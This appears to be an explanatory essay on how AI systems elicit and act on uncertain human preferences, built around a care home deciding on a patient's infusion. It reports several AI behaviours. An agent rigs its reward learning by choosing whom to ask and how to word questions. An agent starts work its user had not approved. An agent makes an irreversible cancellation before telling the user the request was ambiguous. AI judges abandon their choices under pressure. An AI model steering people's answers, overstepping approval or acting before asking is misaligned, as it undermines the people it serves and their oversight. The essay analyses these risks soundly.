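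A system may keep asking if it mistakes a preference that is not fully defined for one the person has not yet expressed. Suppose it asked the daughter about the infusion on 100 separate occasions and she said yes on 50. It could estimate how often she says yes to within about ten percentage points, but that would not help it decide whether to give the infusion.

### Asking again

One sign of a settled view is that it stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models to produce responses that people rate highly. They suggest repeating a question, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and checking whether someone's answers to related questions are consistent. These tests can help identify "non-attitudes", answers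 from people who have no opinion but reply anyway. They can also reveal constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question brings to mind.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested the stability of people's answers by repeatedly asking which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs came up twice per session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

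The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. On three easy pairs, they gave their most frequent answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time, and only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Someone who answered a pair 20 times by tossing a coin would give their most frequent answer about 59% of the time, so most participants leaned one way. If the daughter gave her usual answer 86% of the time, and that answer were right, a single answer about the infusion would be worth 4.8 instead of 7 under the payoffs used earlier.

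Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On one pair, people averaged 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds on the others. People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims. Such changes may do little harm by the person's own standards, because the two answers are almost equally good. But an unstable answer can also come from a serious conflict. The daughter might feel on Monday that overriding the signature would be a betrayal, and on Thursday that withholding the infusion would be cruel. Her answers would average to a tie, although she didn't think the options were equally good on either day.

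Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Two models of a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule agreed on 89%. So roughly half of the disagreement between two models of the same person would have appeared even if that person's choices had been perfectly consistent. The other half suggests that people weighed the patients' details differently from day to day.

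*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that people's first few choices can be unstable and may not match the preferences they eventually reach. This is a problem for the methods that ask the fewest questions. For example, a system that halves a list of candidates with each answer may finish before the person answering has worked out what they think.

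Testing by repetition also takes many questions. A person who answers yes or no at random will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, and five times in a row once in 16. The system would have to ask the daughter the same question about five times to be fairly sure that she has a view. She would also remember the infusion question far better than anyone remembers one of 60 kidney patients, so her consistency might show only that she remembers her last answer.

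### Changing the words

Rewording a question before asking it again makes people less likely to repeat a remembered answer. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent in meaning, but 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

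A second dataset included 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange twice and changed the score by at least 15 points. Of these, 57% were classified as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person gave a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is unsurprising because hardly anyone has values that bear on a greeting. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only ratings that changed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

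Averaging over many people may not remove the problem. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better-trained model.

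Comparing respondents provides information that testing one person cannot. Two people will both pass every consistency check if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean comforting. If the daughter and the physician each give consistent answers about "respect" but disagree, they may want different things or may mean different things by the word. The system has to ask them what they mean to find out which.

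| What the system finds | A likely explanation | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The answer survives every test | The person has a view and had not expressed it | Acting on the answer |
| The answer changes from day to day | A close call, a real conflict or no view | Asking how much the choice matters to them |
| The answer changes with the wording | They built it from what the wording emphasised | Showing both wordings together |
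| Two people are each consistent but disagree | Different values, or different meanings of a word | Asking what each of them means |

### Framing effects among experts

The care system could try to avoid unstable answers by consulting people with more training, such as the home's ethics adviser. Research on framing effects, in which equivalent descriptions lead people to different judgments, gives only limited reason to expect this to work.

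*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same moral choice in positive terms, such as lives saved, or in negative terms, such as lives lost. In experiments that showed each person only one version, the average difference between the two wordings was half a standard deviation. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results reduced it to 0.22. An effect of that size would turn an even split under one wording into roughly 59 to 41 under the other, so wording matters for most moral questions but does not outweigh everything else.

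Wording can matter far more in particular cases. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Participants could choose a programme that would certainly save 200, or one with a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants were told how many people would die under each programme instead of how many would be saved. Across this scenario and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 79% of the philosophers took the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

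The philosophers also judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway railway car by causing another person's death. The order in which they read the versions affected their judgments about as much as it affected other academics'. Specialists in ethics, and philosophers who said their opinions had been stable beforehand, were affected no less.

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople in a large preregistered study. By a strict statistical standard, only the framing of the disease problem affected the philosophers' judgments. Laypeople were also affected by whether a question mentioned the swimmers an action would save or the fisherman it would kill. This suggests that training may help with some framings, but the overall difference between the groups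 was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody can predict which framings the experts will resist.

The order in which people judge two cases can affect their judgments even when one case is plainly worse. Geiser, Silver and Small (2025) report seven preregistered experiments with 6,075 American adults in *Reluctance to Downplay*. In the first, people chose punishments from 0 to 10 for two celebrities accused of sexual misconduct, one much more serious than the other. The average gap between the punishments was 2.9 points when people judged the milder case first and 2.1 when they judged the worse one first. The share who punished both equally was 6% with the milder case first and 17% with the worse one first. Geiser and colleagues think people don't want to seem to play down wrongdoing.

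A care system that asks its most serious questions first could meet the same reluctance. If the daughter has just condemned a plan to restrain her mother, she may find it hard to say that a locked garden gate is acceptable. So the order that makes the best use of her time may also make her answers less precise.

### When the question changes the answer

Wording and order affect what people say when asked, and a system can also affect what they believe they said. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better response from pairs of AI responses. On four trials per person, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star and, after the swap, praised the other response as specific and accurate, although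 it contained factual errors.

The participants had no stake in these texts, and the page didn't show the two responses side by side. The daughter would be much more likely to notice if the system told her she had refused the infusion when she had agreed to it. A subtle error is more worrying. If she says her mother's signature "matters a great deal", and the system later asks her why it matters most, she may supply a reason and come to believe it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had accepted a switched choice later made choices that matched it, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

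A system could also steer people toward a particular answer by deliberately persuading them, not only through the order of its questions. Wu cites evidence that language models can be substantially persuasive on political questions after additional training.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu calmly and falsely told fifteen models, mostly from earlier generations, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this. But when the experimenter correctly described a model's choice and pressed it to change its mind, the typical model did so 91% of the time.

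The usual measurements would not reveal that something had gone wrong, either. Reward models learn from people's choices to score responses. Wu trained reward models on data in which some of the choices were reversed, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% were reversed. Reversing 30% did far more damage when the reversed pairs were close calls, which are the ones on which people are least likely to have a firm view.

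### Learning that an agent can rig

An agent that both learns its goal from people and earns its reward by that goal has a reason to influence what they tell it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when it can do so. Let h be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and let μ be the environment it is in. A learning process gives P(R | h), the probability that R is the right reward function after history h. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) links reward functions to environments alone, so that

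P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments.

The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment. A weaker condition looks only at averages. Before acting, the agent can calculate the average reward function that it expects to learn under each policy:

Σ P(h | π)·P(R | h)·R, summed over histories and reward functions.

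The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history. Otherwise, the agent can change the average by choosing a different policy, and the process is riggable.

One example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 if that is the child's goal, while becoming a doctor earns 1 if that is the goal.

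- If the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the child expects the same average from both. But the child can still influence it, since the choice of parent decides the career whenever they disagree.
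- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can earn 10 by asking the mother and only 1 by asking the father.

In the third case, the child would be choosing the goal, although it would describe this as learning. It would ask the mother even if asking reduced the reward by 1 under both goals, because 9 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents on a grid version of the problem. One agent could predict with certainty that its mother would say "banker", but it still went to ask her because its goal could change only after it heard the answer. Its reward was 9.5, compared with 9.9 for an agent that went straight to the money. Another agent could predict with certainty that both parents would say "doctor". Its goal would remain an even mixture of the two careers until it asked, so it never asked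 and took the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own goal and −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it. Riggable learning can therefore lead an agent to waste people's time with pointless questions and still skip important ones.

Suppose a system asks a daughter whether to treat her mother. She will say yes if the question mentions the mornings when her mother could recognise her, and no if it mentions the promise her mother signed. If she has no settled view, the system has no preference to discover, and its wording determines her answer. A system that scores more easily by treating patients than by leaving them alone will then mention the mornings, and it can do so without saying anything false.

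Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy, in which the agent pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. The child's goal, for example, becomes whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not the child asks her. The home could define the goal as the answer the daughter would give to a standard question from a nurse who had never spoken to the system. The system would then gain nothing by choosing its words, but someone would have to decide on the standard question. The remedy also reduces flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues think a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that preventing this requires rigorously defining terms in advance, even "asking" and "parent".

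### Futures that win approval

Armstrong uses "siren worlds" to show how a wide search could mislead a judge even if nobody intended it to. He first imagines a malicious AI that may only propose future worlds for people to inspect and approve, each with an honest plan for bringing it about. The AI designs a world that is wonderful wherever an inspector is likely to look and terrible elsewhere. Such a world might even seem to teach the inspectors what they value by confirming their half-formed ideas.

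He then removes the AI from the story. If worlds like this are possible, a search through all possible futures for the one that people would approve of most strongly could find them without any malicious designer. It would also find what he calls marketing worlds, which hide no particular evil but are optimized entirely to make a good impression. A truly good world would seldom rank highest in such a search, because the people in it would put their effort into more worthwhile things than making their world look good.

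This is a thought experiment, and it gives no estimate of how common such worlds are. It depends on a very wide search that maximises approval. Armstrong suggests limiting either the search or the maximising, for instance by comparing only the outcomes of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, or by accepting the first satisfactory world. The 25 decisions would leave about 33 million futures, which he expects to include an acceptable one but probably no marketing world.

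In the care home, the way the system presents the plan is as much a danger as the plan itself. The system could write thousands of accounts of life after the infusion and show the daughter the one most likely to win her consent. She would be harder to persuade if she already had a firm view, but if she has none, a few true details may be enough to create one, and she may feel that the account helped her understand what she wanted all along.

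### Better answers or more answers

People can often decide if they have time, a clear explanation and somebody to talk to. Explanations should help most when the daughter can't answer because she lacks a fact, such as how soon the infusion wears off.

The evidence on reflection alone is less encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The median time for the first trolley case rose from 49 seconds to 98. Reflection made people less likely to rate two trolley cases as equally bad, but it did not reduce the effects of order or framing. But a minute and a half alone with a hypothetical case is a weak test of deliberation. In a family that talks for an evening, people can point out what the others have overlooked.

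In the same study, participants who answered a second scenario with the opposite framing made less extreme choices than people who saw that framing first. Showing the daughter both descriptions of the infusion might therefore reduce the influence of each. But the participants may simply have wanted their second answer to match their first.

Evidence that people changed their opinions doesn't by itself show that reasoning changed them. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* examines Kumar and Campbell's claim that people often revise their moral opinions after noticing that they have treated similar cases differently. It finds that Kumar and Campbell support this claim with three papers, all about order effects. An earlier case can affect a later judgment without any reasoning about consistency. For example, considering the plan to restrain the patient first might affect how someone judges the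 locked gate.

An AI assistant could gather the facts, explain the drug and point out where the daughter's answers conflict. But it would also choose what to emphasise, and if it gave way under pressure as Wu's models did, it would be little use for testing her opinions. Wu recommends that people deliberating state their criteria before they commit to an answer. The daughter could write down what would count for and against the infusion before she hears any recommendation, which would at least make it easier to notice if the assistant changed her priorities.

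Such a conversation can end in a decision even if her preference was underdefined. The law gives surrogates the authority to make some such decisions, and a choice can be legitimate even if nobody held that view beforehand. The system can act on the decision for this patient, but it shouldn't conclude that her mother always wanted the infusion, or use the decision as evidence of what 399 other families would want.

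Suppose quick answers to questions like the one about the infusion are right 75% of the time, and a longer conversation raises this to 90%. With the earlier payoffs, each quick answer is worth about 3.2 and each one from a longer conversation about 5.5. The physician has 60 hours a month, which isn't enough to answer all the waiting questions.

| Time per answer | Chance of being right | Answers in 60 hours | Total value |
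|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 120 | 378 |
| 45 minutes | 90% | 80 | 437 |
| 60 minutes | 90% | 60 | 328 |

The longer conversation is worthwhile if it takes less than about 52 minutes. Beyond that, the physician would do more good by giving twice as many people a worse answer. If quick answers are right only 60% of the time, however, two-hour conversations are better, because thirty of them would be worth 164 in total and 120 quick answers only about 100. Long deliberation is therefore best kept for questions on which quick answers are almost useless, but the system has to use some of its queries to find out which questions those are.

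The table also leaves out how spending longer on each question delays everyone else in the queue. If ten questions arrive in an eight-hour day, spending 45 minutes on each instead of 30 raises the mean time to an answer from 80 minutes to 12 working hours. At an hour each, the queue grows without limit.

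## What the system does while a question waits

A value concept may split while the physician is asleep, and the care system has to do something until an answer arrives. Its default affects how much the answer is worth. Suppose that plan X is worth 10 under one extension of a patient's wishes, which has a probability of 0.9, and −1 under the other, while plan Y is worth 2 under both. With a perfect answer, the system could always pick the better plan, for an average of 9.2. If its default is plan X, which averages 8.9, the answer is worth 0.3. If its default is plan Y, the answer is worth 7.2. A poor default can therefore make a question look 24 times as valuable and fill the queue with questions that a better default would have made unnecessary.

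### Assuming the worst

A system that judges each plan by its worst result under any extension will choose Y, because 2 is better than −1. That choice gives up 6.9 in expected value to avoid a one-in-ten chance of ending up 3 worse off. Y would have the higher expected value only if the first extension had a probability below about 27%.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used worst-case choice to protect a robot from its designer's oversights. Their simulated robot has to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt to grass. Alice tests her reward on a map without lava, and the robot then meets a map on which 5% of the squares are lava. Any weight for lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's map, so her reward reveals nothing about what she thinks of lava. The robot draws a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and takes the route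 ξ with the highest value of

min over the sampled w of w·φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the route, such as how much grass it crosses, and w gives each feature a weight. Averaging over the sample would waste what the robot knows about its own uncertainty, because it would choose the same route as a robot that was sure of the average weights.

On simple maps the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava. It usually did so even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. A care system would have a similar weakness if it read only nursing summaries that recorded tears as "tired".

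The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem. Worst-case choice would likewise withhold the infusion from a patient who would have welcomed it, and the proposed remedy is to ask someone, which the system is already waiting to do.

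Worst-case choice also depends on the reference point that the system counts as zero. With the earlier payoffs, giving the infusion is worth 10 under extension A and −20 under B, while withholding it is worth 0 and 8. If the system measures everything relative to withholding, the infusion scores 10 under A and −28 under B, so the system withholds it. If it measures everything relative to giving the infusion, withholding scores −10 under A and 28 under B, so the system gives it. If the reference point is the patient's current treatment, the same rule would therefore continue the infusion for a patient already receiving it but never start it for another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. The average features of the training map worked best, probably because their test maps were so similar to the training map. A new treatment has no such obvious reference point.

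In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong objects that taking the minimum ignores trade-offs. If an agent's worst-case score depends on one thing that has already gone wrong, the agent would sacrifice almost any amount of everything else for a tiny chance of improving it. If a patient's sleep were beyond repair, the care system might give up nearly all her comfort and company for a negligible chance of a better night. Armstrong argues that any good reason for using the minimum can be built into a weighted average instead, so that the danger behind it is weighed against other gains. A commenter replies that worst-case reasoning makes sense against an opponent choosing where to lay landmines. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* also disputes that averaging fully overcomes Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it.

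Armstrong proposes that an agent's caution should grow with the degree of splintering. Existing cautious designs have settings for the level of caution, such as how far an agent may depart from ordinary behaviour, but he thinks these settings don't indicate when an agent needs more caution. He would have an agent act normally while the natural extensions agree, become cautious when they diverge, and very cautious when they diverge a lot.

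His measure of splintering compares tailoring actions to each extension with choosing one action for the mixture. It gives 0.3 for plans X and Y and 7 for the infusion. One simple way to use it is to score each plan as

(1 − s) × its average payoff + s × its worst payoff,

and let s rise from 0 to 1 as the measure rises. Plan X then wins until s reaches about 0.7. At 0.3 the system would probably take plan X, while at 7 it could be close to worst-case choice. The designers still have to decide how much caution a score of 7 calls for, and the score can't reflect an extension that is missing from the list.

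Recent methods for training AI models also use graded caution. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an action's score when the model is unsure of its value or simulated annotators disagree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalizes unfamiliar text when a system generates several answers and picks the highest-scoring one, which made the system less likely to pick bad answers that happened to score well. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that conservative initial training can make a model exploit errors in its reward more when it continues learning. Unfamiliarity is also only a rough sign of a value split, since a new type of wheelchair is unfamiliar but gives the system no reason to doubt what the patient wants.

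### Giving each extension a share

The system could try to do reasonably well under all of the extensions instead of guarding against the worst one. Armstrong told Filan that human preferences tend to have diminishing returns, which makes compromises easier. Most people have never worked out how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but hardly any of their possible answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people. He suggested that one way to combine extensions is to add up the logarithms of their scores.

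Suppose that a carer has ten hours a week for a patient. Under one extension of her wishes, with a probability of 0.6, she wants outings, and under the other she wants quiet company in her room. If every hour counts equally, the system gets the highest average by spending all ten hours on outings. If the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.45, it switches all ten to quiet company. With logarithms, it chooses the number of outing hours x that maximises

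0.6·ln(x) + 0.4·ln(10 − x),

which is 6. At 0.45 it would choose 4.5. Neither extension ends up with nothing, because the logarithm of a number close to zero is hugely negative, and a small error in the odds shifts a small amount of time.

Logarithms also help with comparing stakes. Multiplying every payoff under one extension by ten only adds a constant to its logarithm, so the best division of the hours stays the same. But each extension now needs a meaningful zero. If a patient already gets five hours of outings from her family, the system should count those too, which changes the best division.

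Armstrong makes a similar argument in *When Goodharting is optimal*, using a robot that is unsure which of two squares it should occupy. If every turn on the right square counts the same, the robot should go to the more likely square and stay there. If returns diminish even mildly, it should keep visiting both. This result requires the right reward to be among the candidates, with a fair probability and a comparable scale. One commenter adds that it may be hard to infer how quickly returns diminish, and that a wrong guess could bring back a milder version of the original problem.

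The method works when extensions compete only for something the system can divide, such as time, money or space. Armstrong's extreme example is a goal of making paperclips, which is easy to combine with human flourishing because there can be more of both. But the home can't divide the decision about whether to begin the infusion. One of the extensions also gives treatment a score of −20, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

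Filan's objection about reversed extensions, which he illustrated with his bank balance, goes further, and logarithms don't answer it. Let u be the score of an outcome under the ordinary extension and −u its score under the reversal. One of the two is negative unless both are zero, so their logarithms never have a sum. The designers could add a constant c to both scores, but the system would then maximise

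ln(c + u) + ln(c − u) = ln(c² − u²),

which is highest at u = 0. The system would work to keep the bank balance in the middle, where nobody wants it. Even if the reversal had a weight of only 0.1, the system would stop at u = 0.8c.

Armstrong accepted that strictly antagonistic values don't combine well, and called his suggestion "more a placeholder than a full method". One of his examples is a goal that values extreme suffering, where every gain is a loss for human happiness. He relied mainly on his rule that a reversal needs evidence, and added that most real cases involve trade-offs between values rather than opposites.

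That rule removes the strange reversals but not the conflict over the infusion, because the patient's yes and her signature are evidence for opposite decisions. Armstrong acknowledges the general problem in the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, where he writes that diminishing returns can soften a conflict in which pursuing one goal makes another harder to achieve, but can't solve one in which progress on the first directly sets back the second.

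### Avoiding the split

Sometimes the system can avoid the situation that would split the concept. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong considers a race of beings created to enjoy slavery. Once they existed, freeing them would serve no purpose, but he thinks there is a good case for never creating them. Likewise, someone who must eat an animal should prefer one that wants to be eaten, though growing the meat in a vat would be better. He proposes an automatic penalty for situations in which a strong preference loses its usual associations.

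Other preferences can override the penalty. Armstrong notes that the old associations around sexuality no longer hold, and that people may be content with the result after reflection. He admits that the penalty adds a bias towards the status quo, but defends it as prudence about values. A commenter asks whether people in a world with different values should move to ours. If not, people in both worlds would be protecting whatever values they happened to start with. Armstrong answers that he is trying to work out the values of actual people, so their present values have a special status.

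Another comment gives a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on favouring the present. A system that maximises its estimate of what people want will seek out any situation it has greatly overrated, whereas underrating a situation only makes it miss an opportunity. It is therefore safer to guess low when in doubt. This argument is strongest for systems that search widely, and these systems also produce more splits.

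The essay *models of preferences in distant situations* applies the idea to computer copies of human minds that closely resemble the originals but have lost something in the copying. The copies might seem to have preferences, but human flourishing might have disappeared entirely, so the essay suggests avoiding the situation instead of working out what they prefer. Similarly, a care home could decide not to use drugs that change what patients want until someone has settled whose wishes would count afterwards. Patients whom the drugs would have helped would then go without them.

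Limiting the system's tasks also prevents some splits. Arbital's case for task-limited AI is that each task ends after a bounded amount of effort, in a bounded region of space and time, so the system doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. A care system told to "book Tuesday's appointments" has much less opportunity to find a bizarre plan than one told to "respect her wishes" for the rest of her life. The staff then have to connect the appointments to what she wants. Arbital adds that people who direct a powerful task-limited system face a continuing temptation to misuse it.

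The home could also limit its changes to the rate at which people can answer the questions those changes raise. Suppose there are 300 splits a month, 200 from the system's own reorganisations and 100 from patients' illnesses and new treatments, and the physician can answer questions about 120. Slowing the system doesn't reduce the other 100, so only 20 answers are left for splits from reorganisations, and the system has to cut those splits by 90%. It would have to cut them further to keep the queue short. If illnesses and new treatments alone produced more than 120 splits a month, stopping every reorganisation would not be enough.

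### When waiting does the harm

All of this is easier if doing nothing is safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) makes that assumption explicit in a model of an agent with no mentor to ask. In each round the agent either abstains and gets a guaranteed reward of 0, or acts and gets a reward that is at most 1 but may be arbitrarily far below zero. It knows that acting is beneficial in a fully familiar situation and that similar situations have similar results. Plaut proves that an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. An agent that is cautious enough about unfamiliar inputs can learn without such losses. But the model assumes that abstaining is safe, and a hospital can't always assume that.

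Suppose the patient with the signed refusal develops pneumonia on a Saturday night. The on-call doctor thinks hospital treatment would probably save her, but the refusal covers it. The patient is gasping and asks for help, and her daughter is unreachable until Monday. If the system waits for the daughter, it has in practice chosen to enforce the refusal.

Worst-case choice is little help here, because letting her die when she wanted treatment and treating her against a refusal she meant are both terrible. The choice of reference point could settle the matter without anyone having thought about it. A compromise helps more, because the home can give her oxygen and some antibiotics without sending her to a hospital. These may keep her alive until Monday, but they may be too weak. It is too late to avoid the split, although the staff could have asked the daughter about pneumonia before winter.

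English law has a default for part of this problem. While someone seeks a court's decision about an advance refusal, the Mental Capacity Act allows carers to give life-sustaining treatment or prevent a serious deterioration. This temporary default keeps both options open, since a hospital can stop treatment later but can't revive her. But if the refusal was valid, she will have spent her last days in the place she wanted to avoid.

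A general preference for inaction would be worse than a specific rule like this. *Better difference-making views* argues that people who try to avoid making things worse than some default give that default a special status that may not be justified. Almost any action has some chance of backfiring, so this kind of caution can lead to general inaction. A care system can reduce the problem by treating "wait" as an action with its own payoffs under each extension, and recalculating those payoffs as the patient's condition changes.

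Competition, however, pushes homes to let their systems guess. A home whose system waits for its physician to answer will look slower and more expensive than one whose system guesses, and the guesses may not cause visible trouble for years. Christiano thought that a system that needed people to set its short-term goals, instead of predicting what they would say, would be "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage". Yudkowsky denied that it would be at a computational disadvantage. It could still be at a commercial disadvantage, because even a system that computes quickly may spend most of the day waiting for people.

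Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* gives an anecdotal example of this pressure. When Milco investigated why Claude Code kept starting unapproved work, the agent produced a passage that it attributed to its own instructions. According to the passage, the user was not watching and asking for permission "will block the work". An agent's report about its instructions is weak evidence, but the reasoning is familiar to anyone who has left a program running overnight and found it waiting for a click. By Milco's account, the passage covers reversible decisions, for which going ahead is often sensible.

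### Acting first and correcting later

If people can easily undo a mistake, the system can act on its best guess and let them object, as REVOIR did when its simulated users could correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate the value of acting as the immediate benefit plus the expected gain from any correction, minus the effort of making that correction. In one comparison, the other methods did not adapt in this way, so they asked more questions and also received corrections.

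For a simple choice, acting first is better when

(chance of a wrong guess) × (harm before the correction + effort of correcting) < effort of answering a question.

Suppose the patient is equally likely to want music in the afternoon or not. If a wrong guess counts as a loss of 0.2, correcting it as 0.3 and answering a question as 1, acting first has an average loss of 0.25, so it is better than asking. For a drug that could cause a harm of 20 before anyone noticed, even a 5% chance of error would make asking better, provided the answer arrived in time.

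*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that another action can reverse, and those that can't be reversed at an acceptable cost. The agent can always discard what it has added to its own working notes, but it may not be able to restore the world outside. Even when it can stop an action, it can't restore the time spent on it, such as six months of the wrong therapy for someone who had two years of recognisable life left.

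Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to take an action doesn't mean the action can be undone. Their experiments with files and databases show that recovery depends on whether the agent saved the earlier state and on what has changed since. They assigned 536 software tools to five levels of reversibility. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their draft label differed from the one implied by the tool's own description. They also tested a guard that uses these levels to decide when to require approval. In all 29 recorded runs where an attack had succeeded and could be traced to an action, the guard stopped that action. A simpler rule, based on whether a tool only reads data or also changes it, stopped 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard added nine requests for approval.

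Nine extra requests would barely affect a physician's queue. But these were software tools, and someone can work out in advance what a software command does. The same tablet may be easy to stop for one patient and cause a fatal fall in another, so a care system would have to judge reversibility case by case.

Many agents also cannot undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined. Undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion, is rarer still. An agent can trace such a mistake only if it recorded, when it acted, which belief led to which action. If the care system learns that it misread a signature, it needs a list of every decision that relied on that reading.

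Some agents report an ambiguity only after they have acted, when it is too late for the user to choose. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one item, including requests for an irreversible cancellation. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in its final message, after making the cancellation, in 63% of the runs in which it acted. It had the information it needed to ask the user first.

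Correction also requires somebody who notices the mistake and still objects to it. A patient too sedated to complain will not correct her sedation, and her daughter may see only that she is calm. The drug for apathy is a harder case because it looks reversible. The home could stop it after a month, but by then the patient would ask to continue. The system would receive no correction, even if the result would have horrified her when she declined the drug. The system therefore needs an answer before the first dose of any treatment that changes the judgment of the person who would have to object.
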